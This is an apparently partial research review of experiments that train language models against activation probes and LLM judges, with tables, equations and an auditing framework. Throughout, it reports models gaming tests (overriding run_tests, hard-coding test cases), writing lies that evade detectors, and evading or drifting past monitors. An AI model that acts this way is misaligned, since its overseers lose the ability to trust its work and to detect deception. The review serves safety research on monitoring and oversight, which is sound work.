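| Replaced by a new probe each time | 0.84 to 0.90 |

Harmfulness was about as readable after training with a frozen probe as after training with an updated one. The original probe did no better when the training probe was frozen. In the replication, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates in both cases. Training with a frozen attached probe thus left the model harmful and also made the original probe much less accurate.

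When Libon and colleagues replaced the probe with a new one after every update, some later layers of the model became harder to read, which does fit Nanda's worry. The AUROC figures above don't show such losses because they come from each model's most readable layer.

Nanda's prediction was also about the long run. A commenter had objected that a model which has so far evaded probes by linear shifts will probably keep doing so, and that updating would then be no riskier than before. The reply in defence of Nanda's position was that repeated updating puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable" and will eventually break it. Fifty updates to a small set of added weights are weak evidence about whether that would happen.

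The best evidence on longer training is a run in which Fel and colleagues trained Mistral against an updated, attached probe for 400 updates. By the end, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not, but new linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. This also counts against the prediction, though the pressure on the probe was weaker than the number of updates suggests. Fel and colleagues had excluded from the penalty any token whose activation grew to more than twice the usual size, and training pushed activations past that limit.

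In one run of a very small network they built, Fel and colleagues also found that frequent updating did move a concept into a form that linear probes can't read. They deleted the concept's direction instead of penalising a score, but the run shows that Nanda's outcome is possible. So far, results from short runs on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, contradict his ranking of the two methods. Those results may not hold in the much longer training of a leading model.

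### What a frozen reader leaves open

A model can't alter a frozen reader, but it writes all the text the reader processes. Fel and colleagues continued training with their frozen-reader reward for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. The original probe still worked, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86, and harmfulness remained at 0.01. But answers to harmful prompts had grown to the maximum length and consisted of moralising monologues or chains of refusal phrases. When asked for a defamatory article about a president, Mistral wrote that it wasn't a lawyer and strongly condemned illegal activities. The models answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts.

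The frozen reader still scored the text correctly, since moralising is harmless, but the reward kept encouraging more of it. In the equivalent long runs with an attached probe, the models produced broken fragments and the original monitor stopped working, so the frozen reader was still the better choice. Fel and colleagues conclude that trainers using a frozen reader need some other limit, such as a stronger KL penalty or a cap on length.

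A model can also find text that the probe misjudges. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that models could learn to evade some probes from reward alone, without gradients through the probe. But they failed to evade monitors that combined evidence from every token.

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, gives a clear example of how this happens. The students trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown puzzles, with no forbidden file, and fitted a linear probe to predict from the activations at the end of the model's reasoning whether its answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC on new problems was 0.98. When the model answered each problem 16 times and the probe picked one answer, accuracy rose from 55% to 67%.

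They then used the same probe as the only reward. Its score and the model's true accuracy stayed close for about 30 steps, then separated. After 100 steps, the probe's average score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy had fallen from 57% to 32%. A second run, started from an earlier version of the model, went wrong almost immediately.

The model had learned to write in the style of a correct answer. Correct solutions in the original training data often had numbered steps and phrases such as "step by step" and "this works", so the probe had learned to associate that style with correctness. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven such features in 8,000 answers from each model. Before training on the probe, 15% of answers contained at least three of them, and after the second run every answer did. The correlation between the style and correctness fell from 0.32 to almost zero. In one answer,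 the model laid out its reasoning neatly but gave an expression equal to 84 when the target was 25.

The reader in this project wasn't strictly frozen, because Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded it from the latest version of the model in each round. Drifting activations may therefore explain some of the rise in the score. But the change in style is visible in the text itself, and a frozen reader wouldn't have protected against it. The model was also tiny, and doing the arithmetic was much harder for it than imitating the style. In Fel and colleagues' version of Countdown, by contrast, the honest solution was easy and the task still rewarded correct answers.

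A robotics experiment suggests that an internal score can be easy to raise and still be useless. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, used a sparse autoencoder to find features inside a robot-control model that seemed to be associated with success. A program chose the proposed movements that scored highest on those features. The robot succeeded in one of four episodes, compared with all four when the original model ran without interference. Choosing movements at random also gave one success in four, so the interference itself may have caused the failures, and the features may simply not have helped. The experiment involved no training and only four episodes, so it is weak evidence about how a model would adapt to such a reward.

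Yeung and Ramaswamy also looked for ways to use a probe in training without rewarding the model for fooling it. In one, they multiplied the probe's score by the result of an exact check on the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could get a reward of at most 0.1, whatever its probe score. In another, they used the probe to choose which four of every eight attempts the model learned from, and set the rewards with the exact check alone. Accuracy didn't collapse in either case. A third design, which they didn't test, would subtract the average probe score of the other attempts from each attempt's reward. An attempt's own probe score would then have no effect on whether training reinforced it.

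All three designs need an exact check of the answer, and a trainer who has one gains little from adding the probe. The first two improved accuracy by 2.8 and 1.5 percentage points, but neither gain was statistically significant when the comparison counted only one attempt per problem.

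## Does training with a deception detector produce honesty or better hiding?

In Countdown, the model had an incentive to cheat but also an easy honest solution, and the honesty training in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* did not reward lying. Developers would most want a deception detector for tasks where cheating earns more reward than an honest solution. On those tasks, penalising deception might make the model honest, or it might only favour deception that the detector misses.

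### Hiding in the activations and hiding in the text

In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built a coding environment in which models start to cheat during reinforcement learning. The models cheat by hard-coding the test cases: they write programs that recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs without solving the problem. Earlier studies of evasion had directly rewarded models for harmful output. In this environment, models could also earn their reward honestly, and the researchers penalised them when a probe detected deception.

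Training against a deception probe can have three outcomes. The model may remain honest. It may write deceptive text while its activations change so that the probe no longer fires (obfuscated activations). Or it may write deceptive text that evades the probe, usually by including a justification for the hard-coding (an obfuscated policy).

We can separate the two kinds of hiding by having the original model read the trained model's answers. Let $s_0(y)$ be the probe's score when the original model reads a text $y$, and $s_\theta(y)$ its score when the trained model reads it. If training replaces a typical deceptive answer $y$ with another one, $y'$, the score changes by

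$$s_\theta(y') - s_0(y) = \big[s_\theta(y') - s_0(y')\big] + \big[s_0(y') - s_0(y)\big]$$

The bracket with $y'$ in both terms compares two models on the same text and measures representation drift. The other compares two texts on the same model and measures hiding in the text. Suppose the score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and the new answer scores 0.7 on the original model's activations. Drift then accounts for 0.5 of the fall and the new wording for 0.2.

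Taufeeque and colleagues found that the obfuscated activations came from drift during reinforcement learning, which occurred with or without a penalty from the probe. The penalty itself encouraged only hiding in the text.

They also argue theoretically that policy-gradient methods, a standard form of reinforcement learning, should have this effect. These methods use the probe's score as a reward but pass no gradient through the probe, so the score affects training only by making some answers more likely than others. All the answers in a batch come from the same weights, so their rewards differ only because their texts differ.

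If drift happens anyway, a probe may stop working even if it was kept out of training. A developer who saves a probe for the final test could then wrongly conclude that the model is honest because the outdated probe detects no deception. The size of the problem seems to vary, since Goodfire's probes worked about as well on its trained model as on the original.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* also reports that models reliably stayed honest when both the probe penalty and the KL penalty were high enough. A high probe penalty plausibly gives detected cheating a lower reward than an honest attempt, while a high KL penalty plausibly discourages text that the original model would have been unlikely to write, such as an elaborate excuse for a hard-coded answer. The KL penalty limits drift in the model's activations only indirectly, because it compares output probabilities.

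### A penalty that seems to have moved the activations

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) reached a different conclusion about drift. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve programming problems without first writing out its reasoning. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests` would check its answer. If the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real tests. A program earned 3 points for passing and another 0.5 for being valid Python.

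Without a monitor, the model learned to replace the tests in all ten runs. Wong and colleagues then subtracted 3 points from the reward whenever a deception probe fired. They had trained the probe on lies, flattery and deliberate underperformance in other tasks, using data from *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Gradients did not flow through the probe's score, but the probe read the activations of the model being trained.

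Most of the penalised runs still ended in cheating. The model first learned to write cheating answers that the probe would have missed even before training. Its activations began to drift only after cheating had become common. Wong and colleagues conclude that a penalty on the reward is enough to teach a model to shift its activations, which contradicts *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

Two observations support the view that the drift was more than a side effect of learning to cheat. First, it was concentrated at layer 22, which supplied the score, and nearby layer 18. Probes at layer 9 showed no drift, and those at layers 27 and 35 gave slightly higher scores than before. Second, there was no drift when the researchers discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them, even though some of those runs also ended in cheating. If learning to cheat were enough to cause the drift, it should have appeared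 in those runs too.

Wong and colleagues measured how large the monitor's penalties were compared with the other rewards early in training. Runs with larger relative penalties tended to drift more, but the relationship was weak. The correlation had a magnitude of only 0.24, so penalty size explained about 6% of the variation in drift between runs.

The theoretical argument might still be correct despite this result. Suppose ordinary training lowers the probe's score more for some cheating answers than for others. The penalty then favours the answers whose scores fell most, so the average drift across the model's answers grows even though no update directly rewards changing the activations. This would also explain why the drift was concentrated near the monitored layer. Measuring drift on a fixed set of cheating answers, written before training, would help test this explanation.

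Drift can happen even when there is no cheating to hide. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to cheat, but the probe flagged about 60% of its answers at the start. By the end the probe flagged almost none, partly because of drift. Since the flags were false alarms, the drift made the probe more accurate on those answers, but it could also make the probe less likely to catch cheating that began later.

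### When the penalty is too weak to need evading

A penalised model that still cheats may not have learned to fool the monitor, because cheating sometimes earns more reward than honesty even after the penalty. Wong and colleagues compare the two rewards for an artificial monitor that is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes at random. A cheating answer earns 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, or 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns more, about 1.25, given that the model solves about 35% of problems when cheating usually starts to rise sharply and that the monitor wrongly penalises some honest answers.

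The same arithmetic applies to the two real monitors, the probe and a larger language model (Qwen3 235B) that judged the text. It uses their error rates on a separate set of answers before training.

| Monitor | Cheating caught | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
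| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Language-model judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Deception probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe's failure is weak evidence that evasion is hard to prevent. The probe missed half the cheating from the beginning, so a model would have earned more by cheating even without evading it.

The judge provides better evidence of evasion. It caught almost as much cheating as the 70% monitor and raised far fewer false alarms, which left cheating and honesty nearly equal in value. Yet the 70% monitor suppressed cheating at least as well, probably because a model can learn to predict the judge's mistakes but not the monitor's random ones.

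Changes in the text support this account. In unmonitored runs, 5% of cheating answers had an explanation after the code, compared with 29% in runs with the judge. The share that printed labelled test results was 5% without the judge and 21% with it. Each feature was only weakly related to the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains why it failed.

The evasion also worked on judges the model had never trained against. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other language models fell by 30% to 34%. A developer who saved one of these other judges for the final test would have had much less protection than they might expect from a separate model.

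### Penalising answers or discarding them

The trainer can also leave flagged answers out of the update. This gives the model no penalty to avoid, but also no reason to stop cheating. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), an earlier version of the benchmark with three runs per method, compared discarding flagged answers with penalising them, using perfect, artificially flawed and real monitors. Cheating rose above 20% in four of the runs that discarded answers and in one of the runs that penalised them. At equal monitor accuracy, though, the rate of honest solutions was about 2.3 percentage points higher with discarding, probably because false alarms didn't discourage good code.

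Discarding was unreliable even with perfect labels. In the later benchmark, the model learned to cheat in four of ten runs, although the researchers removed every answer that replaced the tests without solving the problem, which was their definition of cheating. The model could still earn full reward by replacing the tests and also solving the problem, so it kept practising replacing the tests. Fel and colleagues had similar trouble with discarding in Countdown.

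Discarding flagged answers can also train a model to produce more of the cheating that its monitor misses. In one early run, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge became unreliable on the longest ones. It flagged almost everything, so the few answers left for training were nearly all cheating answers it had missed, and each update taught the model to write more of them.

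In the early benchmark, a penalty based on a probe prevented cheating in all three runs, even though the probe was only 80% accurate during training. But that probe had been trained on examples of the same cheating method, while the probe that failed in the later benchmark had learned about deception from other tasks.

Wong and colleagues tested the value of specific examples more directly. They trained a new probe on cheating answers from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. None of the repeated runs ended in cheating, and the activations didn't drift. In seven new runs with the training problems in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the activations drifted about as much as they had with the deception probe, so good behaviour in these runs didn't mean the probe was still reliable.

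Larger penalties went with less cheating across the runs (a correlation of −0.65), but a penalty can be too strong. When Wong and colleagues doubled the weight of a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of the runs collapsed into useless answers. One such answer to a hard problem just returned the input. It earned the half point for valid code and almost no penalty, so its reward was higher than that of an honest attempt that failed and triggered a false alarm. The researchers count this as evasion because the probe's score had fallen through drift, but the reward also favoured it.

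### What decides between honest and undetected answers

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether a model learns to hide deception in its text, separately from whether its activations drift. Their detector scored a fixed set of answers before the main training began, using the original model's activations. It never scored the model being trained, so training didn't reward that model for changing its activations.

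The DolusChat dataset contains about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI app whether anything unusual has happened. According to the background facts, the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports the incident, while the deceptive one denies it.

Cundy and Gleave trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, with correct labels. They used it on the rest to simulate a company with two kinds of rater. Cheap raters prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and experts prefer the truth. The probe decides which answers go to the experts. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. For each pair, the simulated raters choose the lie with probability

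$$P(\text{lie}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

which is about 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one.

If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a lie chosen without regard to the detector gets an average reward of $2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$. This is less than 1, the reward for telling the truth, whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. So even with a poor detector, a model that couldn't predict the detector's mistakes would do better by being honest.

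The models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, needed a much better detector to become more honest. When the detector caught fewer than roughly 70% of lies, they deceived the user in more than 85% of answers, and almost all of these lies evaded the detector used in training. In one run with a detector that caught 57% of lies, 93% of the model's answers were deceptive. Training with a detector that caught 95% of lies made the model more honest, reducing deceptive answers from about 22% in the original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to 8%.

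Exploration made a large difference. GRPO had the model write eight answers to each question, scored them with a reward model trained on the raters' choices, and reinforced the best, so training could find lies that the detector would miss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns only from the pairs already in the dataset, and it kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, 15% of the DPO-trained model's answers were deceptive, only a modest improvement on the original model.

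DPO was safe because its ability to search was limited, but that limit is also a disadvantage. Methods that let a model learn from its own attempts usually achieve more, and developers increasingly train models on tasks whose answers a program can check. When Cundy and Gleave improved the reward model by giving it the true point values, the detector had to catch about 15 percentage points more lies before GRPO produced honest models.

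The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was weak. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, weak KL penalties led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and stronger penalties brought deception down towards zero. The penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies. At the weakest setting, the model used the same evasive template for every answer, which began by noting that it was responding with caution.

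The model trained against the 57% detector learned to keep its lies just below the threshold for being flagged, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A developer could have caught those lies by lowering the threshold, though this would also have caused more false alarms.

### What deliberate evasion shows

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2026) reports deliberate attacks that defeated some activation monitors. These attacks prove that harmful behaviour can occur without activations that the monitor recognises, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces this result. An attacker keeps the harmful behaviour fixed and searches for a way to hide it, whereas ordinary training can also raise the reward by making the model honest, and the KL penalty discourages some ways of hiding. The worst case matters to a developer who needs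 a monitor to withstand a determined attacker, but choosing a training method also requires knowing which outcome training tends to produce.

### When honesty was the result

Larger models tend to represent deception more clearly, though they might also evade a detector more easily. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues repeated the DolusChat experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, adjusting the KL penalty so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point during training. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The trend was robust only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and the researchers ran few experiments on the largest model.

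Larger reward models were better at recognising the undetected lies that the cheap raters preferred, which should have made deception more likely. But larger models were also more honest before reinforcement learning began, and this compensated. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, the starting model's honesty and the reward model's preference for lies had statistically indistinguishable effects on how much the final model deceived. A KL penalty therefore protects honesty only if the starting model is honest.

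The model also has to be able to succeed honestly. In the coding benchmark, Wong and colleagues replaced some hard problems with easier ones, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without a monitor, the model then learned to cheat in 60% of runs instead of all of them, and it started about 70 updates later on average. This fits Bottman and Oblomkov's finding that a model's early skill at answering honestly can determine whether it comes to rely on bluffing.

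The detector needs to recognise deception in the answers the model actually writes. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a detector trained on other models' answers often misclassified answers written in the trained model's own style. At high detection rates, it flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers. Wong and colleagues used a training task that rewarded biographies too generously for detail. A hallucination probe detected 68% of made-up biographies in a test before training, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Even after they improved how they used the probe, it reduced this form of cheating by only 9 percentage points. A stronger language-model judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier subjects, eliminated the cheating.

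False alarms matter less if an expert reviews each flagged answer. Without that review, a truthful answer that triggers the detector is penalised like a lie, so the model can gain by evading the detector even when it tells the truth. In a preliminary test without expert review, Cundy and Gleave saw deception rise again when the detector was sensitive enough to catch more than 90% of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues later found that training without review worked about as well as training with it, with undetected deception between roughly 10% and 20% for detectors that caught at least 90% of lies.

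## Where does a suppressed concept go, and can an auditor still find it?

If a probe no longer detects a concept after training, the concept may still be in the model's activations in a form the probe can't read. Fel and colleagues worked out what happens to the concept in networks small enough to analyse with equations, then looked for the same effects in image classifiers. They found that the network may encode the concept along a new direction, stop encoding it at the layer where the trainer intervened, or keep it there in a form that no linear probe can read.

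### How a deleted concept comes back

Their simplest network has two layers and no nonlinear steps. Suppose its input contains a core feature $c$, which the developer wants it to use, and an unwanted feature $u$. The two are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer, the encoder, writes each feature to its own coordinate of the activation. The second layer, the head, multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results. The correct answer is $y = wc + \beta u$, where $w$ is the weight the head has already learned for the core feature and $\beta$ measures how useful the unwanted feature is to the task.

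The developer now deletes the coordinate that holds $u$, and keeps deleting it while training continues. The head can use only the surviving coordinate, whose value is $c + ku$. Here $k$ is the amount of the unwanted feature that the encoder writes into that coordinate, and it starts at zero. The prediction and its error are

$$\hat y = w(c + ku), \qquad \delta = \hat y - y = (wk - \beta)\,u$$

If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$, its derivative with respect to $k$ is $w(wk - \beta)u^2$. Since $u^2$ averages 1, gradient descent with a learning rate of $\eta$ changes $k$ by

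$$\Delta k = \eta\, w\,(\beta - wk)$$

With a usefulness of 0.5, a head weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises $k$ from zero to $0.1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The next step adds 0.045. If the head weight stays at 1, $k$ reaches about 0.44 after 20 steps, and the network has regained 88% of its original use of the feature.

Deleting $u$ from a trained network adds an error of $-\beta u$ on every example, and training can reduce that error by encoding $u$ somewhere else. The new encoding can therefore form without a leftover trace of the old one. If the feature were useless to the task, $\beta$ would be zero and training would not rebuild it. The old encoding stays unchanged because the deleted coordinate no longer affects the output and so receives no gradient.

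The same thing happens when the activation has many coordinates. Let $W_u$ be the list of weights with which the encoder writes $u$ into the activation, and let $P$ be the projection that deletes the unwanted direction. One step changes $W_u$ by

$$\Delta W_u = -\eta\,(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta u]$$

where $w$ is now the head's full list of weights and $Pw$ is the part that survives the deletion. Immediately after an exact deletion, $\mathbb{E}[\delta u] = -\beta$, so the concept starts to grow along $Pw$. A very strong penalty on the activation along a fixed direction has the same effect in this network, since it also forces that component to zero and leaves the others free.

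Deeper networks have more places to rebuild the concept. In a residual network, the design behind today's language models, each block of layers adds its output to a running total that later blocks read. Fel and colleagues show that training pushes every block before the deletion to write the concept back. When they tested this in a small residual network, a linear probe could read the deleted feature perfectly again within 100 training steps.

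The new encoding also overlaps with the features the developer wants to keep. It grows along $Pw$, the direction the head already uses to read the core feature, so deleting the concept again also removes some of the core feature. In the small residual network, a second deletion during the first 1,000 steps cut accuracy to between 42% and 56%, while a model that never used the unwanted feature could have reached 61%.

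A short training run may preserve some of the benefit of deleting an unwanted feature if the core features carry much of the same information. The network then recovers part of the lost performance by relying more on the core features, and returns to the unwanted feature only slowly. In the calculation for a correlation of 0.95, the network at one point has recovered 98% of the lost performance but only 53% of its old reliance on the unwanted feature. With no correlation, recovering that much performance would bring back 86% of the reliance. Training to convergence restores all of it in either case, so this argument favours brief fine-tuning over long training.

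### Birds and their backgrounds

Waterbirds is a standard test of whether an image classifier uses the bird or the background. Fel and colleagues built a version in which all 2,066 training images showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The test images showed both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

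They fine-tuned all the weights of DINOv2, a pretrained image model. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Penalising the influence of the background direction on the final layer's output raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how they measured influence. They had estimated that direction by placing 64 other birds on both backgrounds and subtracting the average activations for one background from those for the other, so a small set of paired images supplied information that the training labels lacked.

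The penalty worked best when the researchers kept updating the direction. When they left it fixed, accuracy still rose, but the network's encoding of the background moved away from the penalised direction, as the two-layer model predicts. Updating the direction every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95% and kept it there. When they updated it every 5,000 steps, the background's influence grew back between updates, and accuracy dropped for a while after each one.

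How often to refresh depends on how quickly the network rebuilds the concept. The equation for $\Delta k$ shows that rebuilding is faster when the learning rate is higher or the concept is more useful, so those cases need more frequent refreshes. Each refresh also removes the encoding the network has just rebuilt, which restores the error and makes the network start rebuilding again.

A concept may also occupy several directions from the start. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays where every patient with the condition also had a chest drain. Drains differ in position and angle, and penalising a group of eight directions worked better than penalising one.

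### When the concept disappears

How a trainer measures influence can determine whether the network stops using a concept or stops encoding it. One of the penalties uses only the slope of the output along the background direction. Another multiplies that slope by the amount of background present, so a slope of 0.8 and an amount of 2 give an influence of 1.6. The network can bring this product to zero by ignoring the background (a slope of 0) or by no longer representing it (an amount of 0).

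Penalising the slope alone left the original background probe almost perfectly accurate at DINOv2's final layer, while penalising the product pushed the network towards removing the background from its activations. Fel and colleagues then varied how much of the gradient could reach the amount. The background stayed as readable as after ordinary training until the gradient passed a critical level, above which the original probe abruptly lost its accuracy. A trainer who wants to preserve the monitor can block the gradient to the amount, so that the penalty changes only how the network uses the concept.

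In one set of runs with the product penalty, newly fitted probes could still detect the concept far above chance, though their AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.84. A nonlinear probe scored at most 0.02 higher than a linear one, so the network seems to have destroyed part of the information rather than hidden it in a nonlinear form. With the same penalty, linear probes could still read the background in ResNet-50, an older image network.

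Losing the background does no harm in a bird classifier, but a language model has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it. Removing the concept of harmfulness from the model's activations could make it worse at refusing such requests and also destroy an auditor's evidence.

### A form that linear probes can't read

A network can also combine a concept with another feature so that neither coordinate reveals the concept by itself. Suppose the core feature $c$ and the concept $u$ are each either 1 or −1, and the network stores the pair $(c,\ cu)$:

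| Concept $u$ | Activations | Average activation | Product of the coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| −1 | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |

A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. Both groups have an average activation of (0, 0), so no choice of weights can make one score higher than the other on average. But multiplying the two coordinates separates the groups perfectly.

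*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves the general rule that, for a broad class of loss functions, linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same average activation. The paper's method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. The proof covers only linear classifiers, and LEACE would not change the four points in the table because their group averages are already equal.

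The next layer of a network can turn this hidden code back into an ordinary direction. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Since $|t| = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$, a layer with four such units can compute

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|a+b| - |a-b|\big)$$

from the coordinates $a$ and $b$. This equals 1 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 for the other two points, so the layer's output contains $u$ in plain linear form.

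Something similar happened on Waterbirds when Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at layer 9 and kept training the whole network. These are the AUROCs for detecting the background at that layer:

| Reader at layer 9 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original linear probe | 0.44 |
| Newly fitted linear probe | 0.59 |
| Newly fitted nonlinear probe | above 0.98 |

Within two more layers, linear probes could read the background again. At layer 9, the activations for land and water images had almost the same average but spread in different directions around it, and later layers could use that difference. The measurements show that the information lay in the spread of the activations, but not that the network used exactly the product in the four-point example.

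### Why frequent refitting can make things worse

When a network rebuilds a deleted concept, a supervisor can find the concept's new direction and delete that too. Fel and colleagues did this every 20 steps in their small residual network, which had one nonlinear block before the deletion and another after it. For about 500 steps, the network rebuilt the concept linearly each time, then it switched to a nonlinear code. By the end, a linear probe explained only 12% to 27% of the variation in the concept just before each deletion, while a nonlinear probe explained about 95%. Another deletion no longer affected the network's accuracy, which stayed at 79%, the highest possible with full use of the unwanted feature.

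The nonlinear code takes longer to appear because it is useless until a later layer learns to decode it, and training barely teaches that layer to decode it until the code is strong. A linear encoding helps immediately because the head can already read it. Repeated deletions give the nonlinear code time to develop. When the researchers removed the nonlinear block after the deletion, the network couldn't decode the product and its accuracy fell to chance.

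These experiments don't show how often it is safe to refit. Refitting every 20 steps produced the nonlinear code in the five runs described above, but in another run of a similar network it left a linear encoding that a probe could find. In that network, refitting at least every 10 steps produced the nonlinear code. Deleting a direction is also harsher than applying a modest penalty.

The danger comes from using the new direction in further training. An auditor can fit a new probe every day without causing this effect, provided nobody uses the result to change the network.

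### Five levels of audit

Fel and colleagues sort monitors by how much of the original one the auditor has to replace. Taken in order, the levels give an auditor a sequence of tests:

| Level | What the auditor uses | If it detects the concept | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged | The existing monitor still works on examples like these | The monitor can't be trusted here, but the concept may remain |
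| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept is still linearly encoded there; if level 1 failed, the encoding changed | The concept is gone from the layer or has taken a nonlinear form |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The information is still there, though the model may not use it | This kind of probe can't find it, which is some evidence that the layer has lost it |
| 4 | New probes at other layers | The network carries the concept elsewhere | The case for real removal is stronger, but not complete |
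| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | The concept is visible in the text or image | The behaviour may have stopped, or the separate model may have missed it |

On the bird classifier trained with LEACE at layer 9, an auditor who stopped at level 2 would have concluded that the background information was gone. Level 3 detects it at the same layer, and level 4 detects it in linear form slightly later in the network. However, layers before the deletion point may still contain the concept even if nothing after that point can use it, so a positive level 4 result from those earlier layers doesn't show that the deletion failed.

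A chance-level result at level 2 may not be evidence that the concept is gone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe must score 0.5 on the data a developer used to fit LEACE. The method guarantees this score whether or not the concept is still readable on new data, so the auditor needs to test on fresh examples.

Even with fresh examples, an auditor who looks only at the overall score can miss a concept that is still detectable within groups. In the four-point example, keeping only the cases where $c = 1$ leaves (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a linear probe can then read the concept from the second coordinate. He and colleagues found that after they applied LEACE to chest X-ray activations, probes could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. They also proved that if a concept is associated with the task label, no method can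 remove its linear signal both overall and within each label without also removing the linear signal for the task.

A failure at level 3 depends heavily on which nonlinear probe the auditor tried. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, hid concepts from particular nonlinear classifiers, but the protection didn't transfer to other kinds. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) therefore tests its erasure method with several kinds of classifier. On one dataset, where always guessing the more common answer is right 50.1% of the time, a small neural network recovered the erased concept with 52.9% accuracy, and a method that compares each example with its nearest neighbours reached 57.3%. Little leakage remained, but an auditor using only the neural network would have missed most of it.

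A network can also hide a concept in ways the levels don't cover. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $u$ are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a network stores $(a,\ b,\ abu)$. Each coordinate has the same average for both values of $u$, and so does the product of any two coordinates. Recovering the concept $u$ requires all three coordinates, whose product is $u$. A nonlinear probe that uses only pairs of coordinates would fail, although a more flexible one might succeed. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a network could use such codes, or spread a concept across layers or words.

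Success at level 3 can also mislead, because a probe may find a concept that the model doesn't use. In the small residual network, a nonlinear probe could read the deleted concept even before training, because random ReLU layers already mix features. Training strengthened this encoding and taught later layers to use it. To learn whether a model still relies on a concept, the auditor has to test its behaviour, for example by changing the background behind a bird. The auditor can also delete the concept's current linear direction and check whether accuracy stays above the best level possible without the concept. If it does, the model must be getting the information in another way.

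### What a newly fitted probe shows

In the language-model experiments that added a probe's score to the training loss, the original probe usually failed at level 1 and a new linear probe succeeded at level 2. This happened with forbidden file access in Countdown and with harmfulness in the replication of Libon and colleagues' work. The networks still encoded these concepts, but in a different way.

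The higher levels support this reading. In the harmlessness runs, Fel and colleagues found that nonlinear probes beat new linear probes by only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. The gain was about the same in models trained without a harm penalty, so there is little sign that the penalty pushed the model to encode harmfulness nonlinearly. The original probes from other layers would have helped an auditor less. Although the penalty acted at layer 19, these probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient had also passed through the earlier layers.

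*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) provides some further evidence that new linear readers are often enough. It studied image classifiers that learn one task after another, with no penalty on any concept. Linear maps from the new activations back to the old ones recovered about as much as nonlinear maps did. This suggests that the recoverable part of ordinary drift is mostly linear, but it is weak evidence about drift caused by training against a probe.

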